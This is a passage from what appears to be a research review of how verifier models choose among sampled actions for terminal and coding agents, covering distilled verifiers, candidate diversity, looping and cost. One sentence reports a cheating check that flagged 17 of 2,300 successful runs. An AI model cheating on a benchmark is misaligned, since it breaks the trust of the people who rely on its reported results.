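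On the 29 tasks that the benchmark labels hard, the distilled verifiers raised the success rate by 2.3 points for the smallest model, 6.9 for the middle one and 10.3 for the largest. The smaller models may have gained less because they proposed too few useful commands. But here too, the larger agents also had larger verifiers, because each distilled verifier started from a model of the same size as its generator.

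Distillation changes only the verifier, so its effect can be interpreted separately for each model size. It added 2.4 points to self-verification for the two smaller models and 3.1 for the largest. These gains are small but suggest that all three agents left some useful commands unused.

A wider range of model sizes does not make the pattern clearer. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder benchmark, self-verification raised TMAX-9B from 21.72% to 27.34% and the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron3 Ultra from 50.94% to 56.18%. The gains are almost equal, although Nemotron3 Ultra is about 60 times the size of TMAX-9B. The two models also used different harnesses.

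Comparing Qwen3.5-9B with TMAX-9B gives only weak evidence against the idea that training narrows an agent's choices. Qwen3.5-9B, which has not had the extra terminal training, gained 2.0 points on TerminalBench-Lite from judging its own commands, while TMAX-9B gained 4.8. If the training had removed most of the useful alternatives, TMAX-9B might have gained less than Qwen3.5-9B. The evidence is weak because the training also changed the verifier, and this comparison too involved two harnesses.

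### Choosing among complete runs

Choosing among three complete runs made TMAX-4B's results worse. The runs it chose succeeded on 34 of the 98 tasks, while an ordinary run succeeds on 38 on average, as a random choice would be expected to. At least one of three ordinary runs succeeded on 56 tasks, so a correct run was often available.

This points to the verifier, although the difference is only four tasks. When the same model chose among runs that had used the distilled verifier at each step, the success rate rose from 43.88% to 46.94%. TMAX-4B may therefore be close to guessing when it compares complete runs, rather than consistently choosing bad ones.

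The larger models gained from choosing among runs, and TMAX-9B gained even more when the two kinds of selection were combined. With the distilled verifier at each step and ordinary TMAX-9B choosing among three finished runs, the success rate was 66.33%, close to the 68.03% that the agent reached in a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. The combined method used no frontier model while the agent was working, but it required three runs per task and distillation data from GPT-5.6 Sol.

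### Tasks that the agent almost always fails

If a small agent's candidates limited it anywhere, they would probably do so on tasks it almost never solves. FeatureBench-Mini has such tasks, which require an agent to add whole features to existing software. Kang and colleagues used the 23 that do not need a graphics processor.

TMAX-9B succeeded in one of 69 runs (1.45%) when it drew a single command per step, four (5.80%) with self-verification, and five (7.25%) with the distilled verifier. The four successes with self-verification came from four different tasks, each solved in only one of its three runs.

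TMAX-9B must have written the commands needed for those extra successes, because a verifier can only choose among the commands the model samples. Low success with one sampled command per step is therefore weak evidence that useful candidates are missing, since a task that takes dozens of steps can fail almost every time even if each step has a fair chance of succeeding.

However, a difference of three or four runs could easily be chance, and 64 of the 69 runs still failed with the distilled verifier. TMAX-27B solved 12 runs with or without self-verification and 16 with its distilled verifier. GPT-5.6 Sol did not serve as a verifier on these tasks, though that test would have been especially useful for showing whether the strong verifier's advantage holds where the small generator is weakest.

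### How many of the eight commands are copies

The harness merges identical commands, so it could easily record how many of the eight were distinct. Kang and colleagues do not report this count for any of the three model sizes.

The saved judgments for TMAX-9B indirectly suggest how varied its commands were. The judgments from the 21 tasks include 8,702 comparisons at 1,355 steps, or 6.4 per step. These comparisons appear to come from the first round of the tournament, in which a step with three or more distinct commands has one comparison per distinct command. If so, at least six of the eight commands were distinct on average at these steps. The average over all steps would be lower, because steps with only one distinct command have no comparisons and are missing from the data. There are no equivalent figures for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models.

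Six distinct commands may also have far fewer distinct effects, because exact matching counts two commands as different even if they differ only by an extra space or the name of a temporary file. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates agreement on which tools to call from agreement on their arguments, and starts from the hypothesis that agents agree much more on the tools. In a terminal, the arguments usually contain the whole command, so an agent could settle on one approach and still produce eight different strings.

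*State-OPD* (2026) measured action diversity directly in a simpler setting, the text game ALFWorld. It drew 16 responses from Qwen3-4B at each of 1,615 points in the game, at a temperature of 1.0. At 44.3% of these points, all the valid responses contained the same action, so a verifier would have had nothing to choose between. Drawing eight responses instead of 16 could only make this more common.

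The researchers then kept the reasoning from one response and regenerated only the action, and the share of points with a single distinct action rose to 88.5%. Most of the variety therefore came from the reasoning, so an agent that reasons once and then samples several actions would mostly get copies of the same action. The TMAX generators avoid this by reasoning separately before each command.

Copies are probably more common in ALFWorld than in a terminal, because ALFWorld accepts only 13 forms of command, such as "open" and "go to", while the same shell command can be written in many ways. Agreement can be a good sign when the next action is obvious, but Qwen3-4B solved only about 14% of the ALFWorld tasks, so many of the actions its responses all agreed on were probably poor.

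*State-OPD* counted actions for only one model size, so it cannot show whether smaller models produce more copies of the same action. *NoveltyBench* (2025), which tested ordinary text prompts rather than agents, found that smaller models repeated themselves less. Models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4o averaged fewer than three distinct answers in ten attempts, while the small models Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.2-1B gave the most varied answers. A model that gives varied answers to open-ended requests won't necessarily produce varied terminal commands, let alone useful ones, but the result is a reason not to assume that smaller models repeat themselves more.

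### An experiment that could separate the two limits

To separate the effects of the generator and verifier, researchers would have to vary one while holding the other fixed. This table arranges Kang and colleagues' results by generator and verifier, with a dash for each combination they did not report.

| Generator | TMAX-4B verifies | TMAX-9B verifies | TMAX-27B verifies | GPT-5.6 Sol verifies |
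|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMAX-4B | 41.50% | – | – | – |
| TMAX-9B | – | 54.76% | – | 68.03% |
| TMAX-27B | – | – | 73.13% | – |

The most important missing results are in the last column. If TMAX-4B also gained about 18 points with GPT-5.6 Sol as its verifier, its candidates would be much better than its self-verification suggests. If it gained only three or four points, a lack of useful candidates would be the likelier explanation. A fair comparison would require the same verification format throughout, since the 68.03% comes from listwise verification and the other results from pairwise.

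A small gain would not show whether the candidates were copies or different commands that shared a mistake. Researchers could find out by giving all the generators the same saved histories and drawing, say, 32 commands from each. They would then run every command in its own copy of the environment and group commands with the same effect.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a suitable measure. It draws 32 responses at each point, groups those that lead the environment to execute the same action, and calculates

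D = 1 − Σ_u n_u(n_u − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of responses and n_u is the number in group u. D is the share of pairs of responses that belong to different groups. It is 0 if all the responses agree and 1 if all differ. If eight commands fall into groups of five, two and one, D is 1 − 22/56, or 0.61. Unlike the number of distinct actions, its expected value does not depend on how many responses the researchers draw.

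Grouping shell commands by effect would take some judgment. Commands that only read files leave the system unchanged, and two of them can print the same information in different formats. Researchers could report both an upper limit on variety, based on exact matching of the text, and a lower limit, based only on changes to files and running processes.

Researchers would also need to know which commands were useful. One way is to let a strong agent continue the task several times after each command and compare the success rates. A single success would not show that a command was useful, because a strong agent can often recover from a bad one. With eight commands and ten continuations of each, this takes 80 partial runs for one step. It also requires an environment that researchers can copy partway through a task. Kang and colleagues give this requirement as one reason they did not measure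 coverage directly.

A low D with few useful commands would mean that the generator keeps proposing the same poor action. A high D with few useful commands would suggest that its varied commands share a mistake, such as a wrong diagnosis. If useful commands were common but the agent still failed, the verifier would be the main problem.

The experiment would need more tasks than TerminalBench-Lite has. With 98 tasks and three runs each, the margin of error on a single gain was about five or six points, larger than any difference between the three model sizes in their gains from self-verification. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many tasks. Bhandari and colleagues used part of this design with larger models, giving two generators the same two stronger verifiers.

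## Two larger terminal agents with a stronger model choosing each action

When two agents share a verifier, a harness and a set of tasks, any lasting difference in their success rates comes from the commands their generators propose. Bhandari and colleagues compared two such agents using Qwen3.6-35B and K2-Horizon-375B, mixture-of-experts models that use 3 billion and 23 billion parameters per token. Selection raised both agents' success rates. The lower-scoring Qwen model gained more from eight candidates per step but still finished more than 20 points behind.

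The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues produced this version by repairing 28 of the 89 tasks in an earlier one (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). Each agent attempted every task four times, for 356 runs per setting, with a limit of eight hours per run.

At each step, the generator wrote k commands at a temperature of 1.0. One of two stronger models, Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then chose one by listwise verification, judging all the candidates in a single call without seeing the generator's reasoning. Its instructions were to pick the command most likely to make real progress, and to penalise commands that repeated a failed action or ended the task too early.

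### Selection as one-step policy improvement

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the generator is the policy. Bhandari and colleagues treat selection as a way to improve that policy one step at a time. Their argument uses three quantities:

- Q(s, a) is the probability of solving the task if the agent executes action a in situation s and then continues without selection.
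- V(s) is the average of Q over the actions that the generator would propose in s. It equals the ordinary agent's chance of success from there.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of action a, which is positive if a is better than the generator's average action.

They prove that selection does not lower performance if the chosen actions have an average advantage of zero or more. The average is over the situations the agent reaches with selection, so a verifier can make some bad choices as long as good ones outweigh them.

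The proof is easiest to follow for a task with a limited number of steps. Executing an action changes the ordinary agent's chance of success from V(s) to Q(s, a) on average, and the advantage is that average change. Over a whole run, the actual changes add up to the final result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus the ordinary agent's chance of success at the start. The expected sum of the advantages is therefore the success rate with selection minus the success rate without it. Bhandari and colleagues prove a version in which later rewards count for less.

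Suppose a generator proposes command A 80% of the time and command B 20% of the time. The ordinary agent then solves the task 40% of the time after A and 65% of the time after B. Its overall success rate, V, is therefore 45%, which gives A an advantage of −5 points and B an advantage of +20. Four draws include B at least once 59% of the time, so oracle selection would raise the success rate to 54.8%, a gain of 9.8 points. A verifier that always chose A when it was available would lower the success rate by almost 5 points.

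Bhandari and colleagues split the average advantage at a step in the same way, into the gain from oracle selection minus the loss from the verifier's mistakes, but they measured neither part. With eight candidates, the Qwen agent gained 7.7 points over runs of about 34 steps, an average advantage of only about 0.2 points per step. Either the choice must have mattered little at most steps, or good and bad choices largely cancelled out.

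### Why copies add nothing

The k candidates are random draws from the generator, so over many candidate sets their mean Q equals V. The gain from selection at a step is therefore also the average of

Q of the chosen candidate − mean Q of the k candidates.

If all the candidates are identical, the two terms are equal and their difference is zero, whichever verifier chooses. In the example, 41% of four-draw sets contain only A, so the entire gain comes from the other 59%. If a generator always proposes the same command in some situation, V equals that command's Q, and the advantage there is zero.

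The difference is also zero for commands that do different things but have the same Q, which may happen when they are based on the same wrong diagnosis.

### Success rates with four and eight candidates

| Generator | Verifier | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | Kimi-K3 | 47.5% | 53.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 47.5% | 52.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Average of the two | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
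| K2-Horizon-375B | Kimi-K3 | 73.3% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73.3% | 77.8% | 76.1% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | Average of the two | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |

The agents without selection scored slightly above other published results. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the larger model's technical report, lists 70.2% for it, and *K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B*, a page on a related model, lists 44.9% for the Qwen model.

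Two candidates did about as well as one. Bhandari and colleagues give no figures for this setting, but only a small gain was likely. In the example with commands A and B, oracle selection gains 4 points with two draws, about two fifths of what it gains with four. If the real agents followed that pattern, two candidates would have added about 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

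Increasing the number of candidates from four to eight helped only the Qwen agent with Kimi-K3 as the verifier, which solved 18 more runs. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the verifier, the Qwen agent solved one fewer. Kimi-K3 used its highest reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used its second highest, which might explain part of the difference.

K2-Horizon's decline from 77.9% to 76.7% is a difference of nine runs out of 712 and could be chance. The time limit may also have contributed, because writing and comparing eight commands takes longer than four. The share of K2-Horizon runs that hit the limit rose from 0.4% to 1.5%. Time limits can distort comparisons between agents. Buchanan and colleagues found that a longer limit closed a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4.

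Selection prevented different failures in the two agents. With eight candidates, the share of runs in which the Qwen agent submitted wrong work fell from 44.9% to 34.6%. K2-Horizon submitted wrong work in about 20% of runs with or without selection. It improved mostly because it ran out of context, the limited amount of text that a model can take in, less often. The share of runs that ended this way fell from 4.2% in ordinary runs to 0.1% with eight candidates.

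In one task, K2-Horizon had to write a C program that behaved exactly like a compiled one. None of its four ordinary runs created the required file, and one ran out of context at step 170 while probing the compiled program. In the run where Kimi-K3 chose each action, seven of the eight candidates at step 47 investigated further or made other preparations, and one drafted the program. Kimi-K3 chose the draft, and the run succeeded.

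Some of K2-Horizon's gain may come from fewer technical failures rather than from selection. The test environment or the grading software failed in 2.2% of its ordinary runs, compared with 1.0% of its runs with four candidates and 0.7% with eight. Those failures count against the agent, so the difference could account for about one point of the gain. Cheating does not appear to explain the gains, since a model that checked all 2,300 successful runs for it flagged only 17, at similar rates with and without selection.

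### Why the lower-scoring generator gained more

With eight candidates, the Qwen agent gained 7.7 points and K2-Horizon gained 3.4. If weak generators gained little because they proposed too few useful commands, the Qwen agent should have gained less than K2-Horizon. The result counts against a simple link between weakness and small gains, but the evidence is not strong. With four candidates, the gains were almost the same, at 5.3 points for the Qwen agent and 4.6 for K2-Horizon. Bhandari and colleagues also give no margins of error for these gains. Kang and colleagues' experiment on smaller agents had a similar number of runs, and its margin of error on a single gain was five to six points.

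The Qwen agent also had more room to improve, since it failed 52.5% of its ordinary runs and K2-Horizon failed only 26.7%. Selection with eight candidates removed about 15% of Qwen's failures and 13% of K2-Horizon's. With four candidates, it removed 10% of Qwen's and 17% of K2-Horizon's. The difference in room to improve could therefore explain the whole difference between the two agents' gains.

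Another possible explanation is the verifier's lead over the generator. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that model's technical report, gives scores on the same benchmark of 88.3% for Kimi-K3 and 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, both at their highest reasoning settings. Bhandari and colleagues report both 82% and 90% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in different passages, but either figure is well above both generators' scores. Kimi-K3 was about 41 points ahead of Qwen and 15 ahead of K2-Horizon. When Kimi-K3 chose among eight candidates, each agent closed about 26% of its gap. With four candidates, the shares were 14% and 32%, so the similar results with eight may be a coincidence. With only two generators, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of the verifier's lead from that of headroom, because the lower-scoring generator has more of both.

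A weaker model's mistakes may also be easier to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones reasoned consistently from an early mistake. The models were judging complete answers, which may be easier to judge than a single command. In the terminal experiment, Kimi-K3 wrote about 40% more text per run when it judged eight Qwen commands per step than when it judged eight from K2-Horizon, although the runs had the same number of steps. One would expect it to write less for Qwen if Qwen's bad commands were obvious.

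An earlier experiment had a similar result for a different reason. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter verifier to predict Q and used it to choose among four actions at each step. On 50 software repairs, the success rate of a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen agent rose from 16.2% to 26.8%, and that of a GPT-4o agent from 22.0% to 27.2%. The verifier had been trained on runs by versions of the Qwen agent and none by GPT-4o. Headroom cannot explain why the Qwen agent gained twice as much, because both agents had plenty of room to improve.

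Zainullina and colleagues also found that a higher temperature helped when there were few candidates. When there were many, temperature made little difference unless it was very low. This suggests that a small set of candidates benefits from added variety, while a larger set is already varied enough. Their gains levelled off at eight candidates, which they attribute to the limits of the verifier.

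### Loops and the alternatives to them

To measure looping, Bhandari and colleagues took 36 hard tasks that K2-Horizon had failed at least once in its four ordinary runs. They randomly picked one run per task for each generator and setting. They then used a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to read every transcript twice and flag runs where the agent repeated the same failed action at least three times without changing its strategy. This definition of looping comes from *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), which lists common faults of coding agents.

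| Generator | Runs with a loop, k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 42% | 26% | 24% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 24% | 10% | 8% |

Selection reduced looping by 14 to 18 points, so the candidate set must often have included an alternative to looping. That alternative could have appeared at the step where the loop would have started, or at an earlier step where choosing it led the agent somewhere else.

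One Qwen run shows how this can happen. The agent had repaired an OCaml compiler, but when it tried the compiler on a small test, the terminal wrongly reported that the compiler's file did not exist. At step 70, five of the eight candidates would have repeated the failed compilation. The other three would have investigated the file, and Kimi-K3 chose one that checked the file's permissions and requested the compiler's version number. That command failed too, but it showed that the file was executable. Two steps later the agent ran the compiler in a different way, and the run succeeded. Three of the four ordinary runs on this task failed after more than 200 steps.

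If each draw had a 5/8 chance of repeating the command, all four draws would be repeats 15% of the time, and all eight only 2%. Even a strong tendency to copy failed calls, as Gumaan measured in much smaller models, may therefore leave the verifier a different command to choose. But if the chance of a repeat were 95%, all eight draws would be repeats 66% of the time, and no verifier could reliably stop the loop.

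Bhandari and colleagues also looked for repeats at single steps, using a program instead of a model. The program marked a candidate as looping if its text, ignoring spaces, matched a command the agent had already executed since its last edit. It excluded commands that only wait or monitor. For Qwen, the verifier chose looping candidates significantly less often than a random choice would, but for K2-Horizon the difference was not statistically significant.

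K2-Horizon's runs may still have looped less because better choices earlier on kept the agent from getting stuck. Runs with eight candidates were also about half as long, so they had fewer chances to repeat anything. But part of the drop could come from the choice of tasks. The researchers chose tasks on which K2-Horizon's ordinary runs had gone badly, then used those same runs as the baseline. New runs would probably have looked better even without the stronger model choosing actions. This problem does not affect the Qwen figures in the same way, because the researchers did not choose the tasks by Qwen's failures, and Qwen's looping fell at least as much as K2-Horizon's.

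The other single-step results also indicate that the candidates varied. Compared with a random pick, both verifiers more often chose commands that edited files or ran tests, and less often chose commands that only read files. These differences were statistically significant for both generators and could not have arisen if the candidate sets had usually contained only one kind of command. Bhandari and colleagues do not report how many of the candidates were distinct.

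Strong models also fail more often in runs where they loop. Chen, Singh and colleagues found in *DeLoop* that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its runs with a loop and 12% of those without, though harder tasks could cause both the loops and the failures. *TIDE* (2026) found that models with more parameters looped less.

### The cost and the remaining gap

Selection used between 3.6 and 8.7 times as much output text as the ordinary agents, measured in tokens.

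| Generator | Steps per run, k = 1 | Steps, k = 4 | Steps, k = 8 | Output relative to k = 1, k = 4 | Output relative to k = 1, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 65 | 40–41 | 34 | 5.2–5.7 times | 8.2–8.7 times |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 70 | 41 | 34–37 | 3.6–3.9 times | 5.6–6.3 times |

K2-Horizon wrote eight commands per step but only about 4.7 times as much text per run as before, because the runs became shorter. The verifiers tended to choose longer commands that did several things at once, which saved steps. These figures leave out the text the verifier reads, which includes the whole transcript at every step. Bhandari and colleagues call the method more of a thought experiment than a practical approach. Kimi-K3 would probably solve more of the tasks by itself than either agent did with its help.

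They also remark that the base model's capabilities cap the gains. The two generators' results support this. Without selection, the Qwen agent was 25.8 points behind K2-Horizon. With the same two verifiers, the gap was 25.1 points with four candidates and 21.5 with eight. Better verifiers might narrow it further, but these two were much stronger than either generator and closed only about a sixth of it.

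The gap does not show what was wrong with Qwen's candidates. One task was to make a Python package work with a newer version of the numerical library NumPy, and one of the package's tests was failing. At step 22, all eight candidates came with the same wrong diagnosis, that the failure was unrelated to the NumPy changes. Five of them rechecked things that already worked. One read the code that had caused the error, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose it, and the run succeeded. The shared mistake left few good commands to choose from.

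The verifiers also made mistakes when good candidates were plentiful. Qwen solved a data-merging task in all four ordinary runs. With selection, six of eight candidates used the required names for the data sources. Kimi-K3 chose one with the wrong names because that candidate wrote and ran its script in a single step, and the run failed. The experiment had no oracle, so it is unknown how many of the remaining failures were of this kind. Bhandari and colleagues also did not test a weaker verifier, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on the verifiers being stronger than the generators.

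## Coding agents that compare alternatives only at selected steps

In Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, each choice among eight commands raised the weaker agent's chance of success by only about 0.2 points on average, and the agent generated more than eight times as much text. If most of the gain comes from a few steps, an agent could sample alternatives only at those steps. Zou and colleagues tried this on software repairs with SWE-Verifier, a 4-billion-parameter model that determines when to sample more actions and which one to execute.

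### A trained critic at every step

Earlier work had compared actions at every step. A coding agent usually runs in a container, an isolated environment that software cannot reliably save and restore partway through a task. The agent therefore can't try four commands, look at the results and go back. Zainullina and colleagues instead relied on their verifier, or critic, trained on 80,000 successful and failed attempts to resolve software issues.

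The researchers restarted attempts that ended before the agent submitted a patch, up to ten times. With restarts, their Qwen agent solved 22.8% of 50 repair tasks without the critic and 32.4% when the critic chose among four commands at each step. Letting the critic also choose among ten complete runs raised this to 44.1%. The agent solved 40.8% of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with eight commands per step and 15 complete runs.

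Choosing better steps also raised the share of tasks solved by at least one of five runs, from 41.8% to 51.2%. But when the critic picked one of those five, its choices solved only 40.0% of tasks, so it missed many correct runs. With the same generator and without restarts, an 8-billion-parameter critic raised the success rate by 4.8 points, compared with 10.6 points for the 70-billion-parameter critic.

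### One score for two decisions

SWE-Verifier scores the agent's proposed action between 0 and 1, based on the task and the history. If the score reaches a threshold, the agent executes the action immediately. Otherwise, the agent samples more actions, SWE-Verifier scores them, and the agent executes the highest-scoring candidate, including the original. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the agent executes an action that scores 0.6 without any comparison, but compares one that scores 0.1 with two alternatives.

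Zou and colleagues built SWE-Verifier from Qwen3.5-4B. They took 500 successful runs by two stronger models and sampled five actions at each step from models of different strengths. They executed these actions, and GPT-5.6 scored each one after seeing its result. SWE-Verifier learned to predict the scores without seeing the results, because the agent must choose an action before any candidate has run. In the best version, it writes a checklist for the proposed action, then scores the action against it.

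Other methods use disagreement among sampled actions to decide when to use more computation. Lee and colleagues add computation for web agents only when the votes among sampled actions are contentious, and *Don't Overthink It* (2026) draws a few actions and continues sampling if they differ. Such a rule adds no computation when all the sampled actions share a mistake. SWE-Verifier can flag a bad action even if the generator would always propose it, but drawing more samples would then only repeat that action. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) argues that uncertainty can show that a step might benefit from more computation, but not that the computation will help.

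### Results on 500 software repairs

The generators were MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each all-step method compared three actions. Costs are relative to the ordinary agent with the same generator.

| Method | MiniMax solved | MiniMax cost | DeepSeek solved | DeepSeek cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.47% | 1.00 | 72.60% | 1.00 |
| Self-verification at every step | 75.27% | 3.35 | 72.67% | 3.99 |
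| Untrained Qwen3.5-4B at every step | 76.40% | 2.26 | 72.53% | 2.03 |
| SWE-Verifier at selected steps | 77.20% | 1.09 | 74.27% | 1.13 |
| Verifier picks among three full runs | 75.85% | 3.50 | 74.30% | 4.19 |
| Oracle selection among three full runs | 82.20% | 3.00 | 80.60% | 3.00 |

SWE-Verifier triggered a comparison at 3.43% of MiniMax's steps and 3.59% of DeepSeek's, or about one and a half steps per task. It had not been trained on any of DeepSeek's actions, so its judgments carried over to another model family.

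However, the gains of about 1.7 points are small, and the reported spread between repeated runs was 1.4 points for the ordinary MiniMax agent and 0.9 with SWE-Verifier. Zou and colleagues also chose the MiniMax threshold using 202 of the same 500 tasks, which may have favoured the MiniMax result. For DeepSeek, they used a fixed threshold, and all four versions of the verifier they tried beat the ordinary agent.

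A version of SWE-Verifier that gives a score without a checklist solved 76.93% of the MiniMax tasks while comparing actions at only 0.45% of steps, or about 106 times across 500 tasks. Those comparisons could account for all seven extra solved tasks, but chance probably contributed.

The low costs also depend on counting calls to SWE-Verifier as free, on the grounds that the model is small and runs locally. SWE-Verifier has to score an action at every step to decide whether to compare alternatives.

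Shorter runs can't easily offset the cost of self-verification at every step. Zou and colleagues calculated that, at typical prices and with the agent's total input costing four times as much as its total output, runs would have to be 66% shorter to break even. The largest reduction they observed was 19%. If the agent compared actions at only 5% of steps, runs would need to be 9% shorter to break even.

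### Correct runs that the verifier missed

The last two rows of the table show that the verifier's selection also limited results. With MiniMax, at least one of three full runs was correct on 82.20% of tasks, but the runs the verifier chose solved only 75.85%, barely more than a random pick would. With DeepSeek, the verifier gained 1.7 of the 8.0 points available.

Most failures still occurred because no candidate was correct. After selection, about 24% of the MiniMax tasks remained unsolved, and for roughly three quarters of those, none of the three runs was correct. The proportion was almost the same for DeepSeek. More runs might have solved some of these tasks.

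The method for choosing among full runs comes from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026). The verifier scores two runs on a 20-point scale, and the software averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. An ordinary judge outputs only one score, which can hide a small preference. On one pair of terminal runs, a judge with a five-point scale produced a tie in 88 of 100 trials. Averaging over the same scale removed the ties and favoured the correct run in 69 trials, so the probabilities contained useful information that the single score left out.

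Kwok and colleagues also tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, with one run from each of three different models. The runs were correct 76.1% of the time on average. The verifier's choices were correct 78.2% of the time, and oracle selection would have reached 84.4%. That is 8.3 points above the average run, compared with gains of 6.7 points for three MiniMax runs and 8.0 for three DeepSeek runs. Mixing models gave little or no more coverage than rerunning one model, though the figures come from different experiments.

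Verifiers may be unable to close part of the gap to oracle selection. In OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, 35.5% of the 138 difficult tasks had hidden tests that required particular implementation details. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. If one of three working patches used that name, oracle selection would pick it, but a verifier would have no basis for choosing it over the other two. OpenAI also found that leading models had memorised some of the benchmark's solutions, so scores on it may overstate how well agents repair unfamiliar software.

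### Why comparing at every step added so little

Self-verification at every step changed the success rate by −0.20 points for MiniMax and +0.07 for DeepSeek. Interchangeable alternatives at most steps would produce this result. For example, an agent might read two files in either order and reach the same repair.

In a preliminary study with MiniMax, the harness called the verifier only if at least two candidates differed. In every setting that sampled three or five actions at all steps, it called the verifier at 89% or more of the steps. The candidates were therefore all identical at no more than about 11% of steps, although different commands could still have had the same effect.

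The alternatives also differed in ways that affected run length. Self-verification shortened MiniMax's runs from 46.4 to 38.5 steps and DeepSeek's from 41.6 to 33.6, so selection must have favoured actions that led to shorter runs, even though it did not solve more tasks. The verifier may also have improved some steps and damaged others, leaving the success rate unchanged. A near-zero change in success rate is consistent with each of these explanations.

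Replaying runs gives more direct evidence. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 499 runs in which an agent had to find the files relevant to a software issue. They resumed runs several times from intermediate points and found that the outcome varied mainly with the task. The effects of single steps were too weak to locate with a practical number of replays. This supports the idea that most alternatives lead to similar results, but it doesn't show that single steps have no effect, and the study covered only finding files, which is the first part of a repair.

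The choice of action does seem to matter at some steps. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to as many as four steps per training run, substituted another action and let the agent finish. They favoured steps where the model was uncertain, especially edits, and skipped those where it was nearly certain of its action. They used the difference between the two final results as a training signal for whether the original action had helped. With the same training time, a 14-billion-parameter agent reached 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% under ordinary reinforcement learning. If the alternatives at the chosen steps had all been interchangeable, these comparisons would have been mostly noise and unlikely to help.

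In another test, Zou and colleagues told MiniMax that a verifier would choose among its actions and asked it to propose diverse alternatives. Its success rate fell from 75.5% to 70.2% with three candidates and to 69.2% with five. The agent's behavior changed most around the point where it would normally move from exploring the code to fixing it. They ran each setting only once, but a loss of 26 to 32 tasks is much larger than the other differences in the preliminary study.

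### Comparisons at the end of a run

The preliminary study also tested at which steps it was worth comparing actions. MiniMax chose among five of its own candidate actions, either at every step or only in one phase of the work, and another model identified the phase. One phase, closeout, covers the steps where the agent declares the task finished or wraps up because it believes the problem is solved.

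| Steps at which MiniMax compared actions | Share of steps | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Fixing the problem | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Validating the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closeout | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Comparing actions at closeout gave the highest score, but the experiment does not establish that closeout is the best phase. Each setting with a verifier was run only once, and closeout scored one task out of 500 higher than validation and three higher than comparing at every step. The results suggest that an agent can skip most comparisons without losing much. The costs exclude the model that identifies the phase.

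Closeout plausibly matters because an agent can often recover from a bad command early in a run but cannot correct a patch after submitting it. Zou and colleagues describe such a case in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. MiniMax had to correct how the library reads units with repeated division, such as `10+3J/m/s/kpc2`. In all four runs, it found the fault, edited `cds.py`, regenerated a second file, `cds_parsetab.py`, and saw the reported examples work. Two runs submitted both files and passed. The other two restored the old version of the second file while cleaning up, submitted only `cds.py` and failed.

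### When similar text has different effects

A filter for near-duplicates could easily discard one of the two options in the Astropy case. The token filter that Zou and colleagues applied to their training data measures overlap by Jaccard similarity:

J(a, b) = |S(a) ∩ S(b)| / |S(a) ∪ S(b)|,

where S(a) is the set of distinct tokens in action a. The formula divides the number of tokens the two actions share by the number that appear in at least one, and the filter's cutoff is 0.8.

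Suppose an agent could write its final patch with either of these commands:

- `git diff -- cds.py cds_parsetab.py > fix.patch`
- `git diff -- cds.py > fix.patch`

If the commands are split into tokens at spaces, the first has seven tokens and the second has six, all of which also appear in the first. Their similarity is 6/7, or 0.86, so the filter would keep only one of them. But only the first patch contains the file that the repair needs.

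Low overlap can be just as misleading. The commands `cat setup.py` and `head -n 500 setup.py` share one token out of five, for a similarity of 0.2. If the file has no more than 500 lines, both print the same text. The second filter, which compares the actions' output, would detect this match. It sensibly ignores empty output, because many different edits print nothing. But it cannot restore an action that the first filter has already dropped.

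The filters may have made the training data less like the choices SWE-Verifier has to make in use. It was trained on distinct actions from several models, but in use all the candidates come from one generator and may differ only slightly. Zou and colleagues suggest that this mismatch explains why the version without a checklist did worse when it compared actions more often. On the 202-task subset, it solved 72.28% of tasks when it compared actions at 0.47% of steps and 67.16% when it compared them at every step. The ordinary agent solved 68.48%, with a spread of about 3.5 points, so comparing at every step may not have actually hurt performance. Adding pairs with similar text but different effects to the training data would test whether the filters caused the problem.

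## Robot policies: more samples from one plan against samples from different plans

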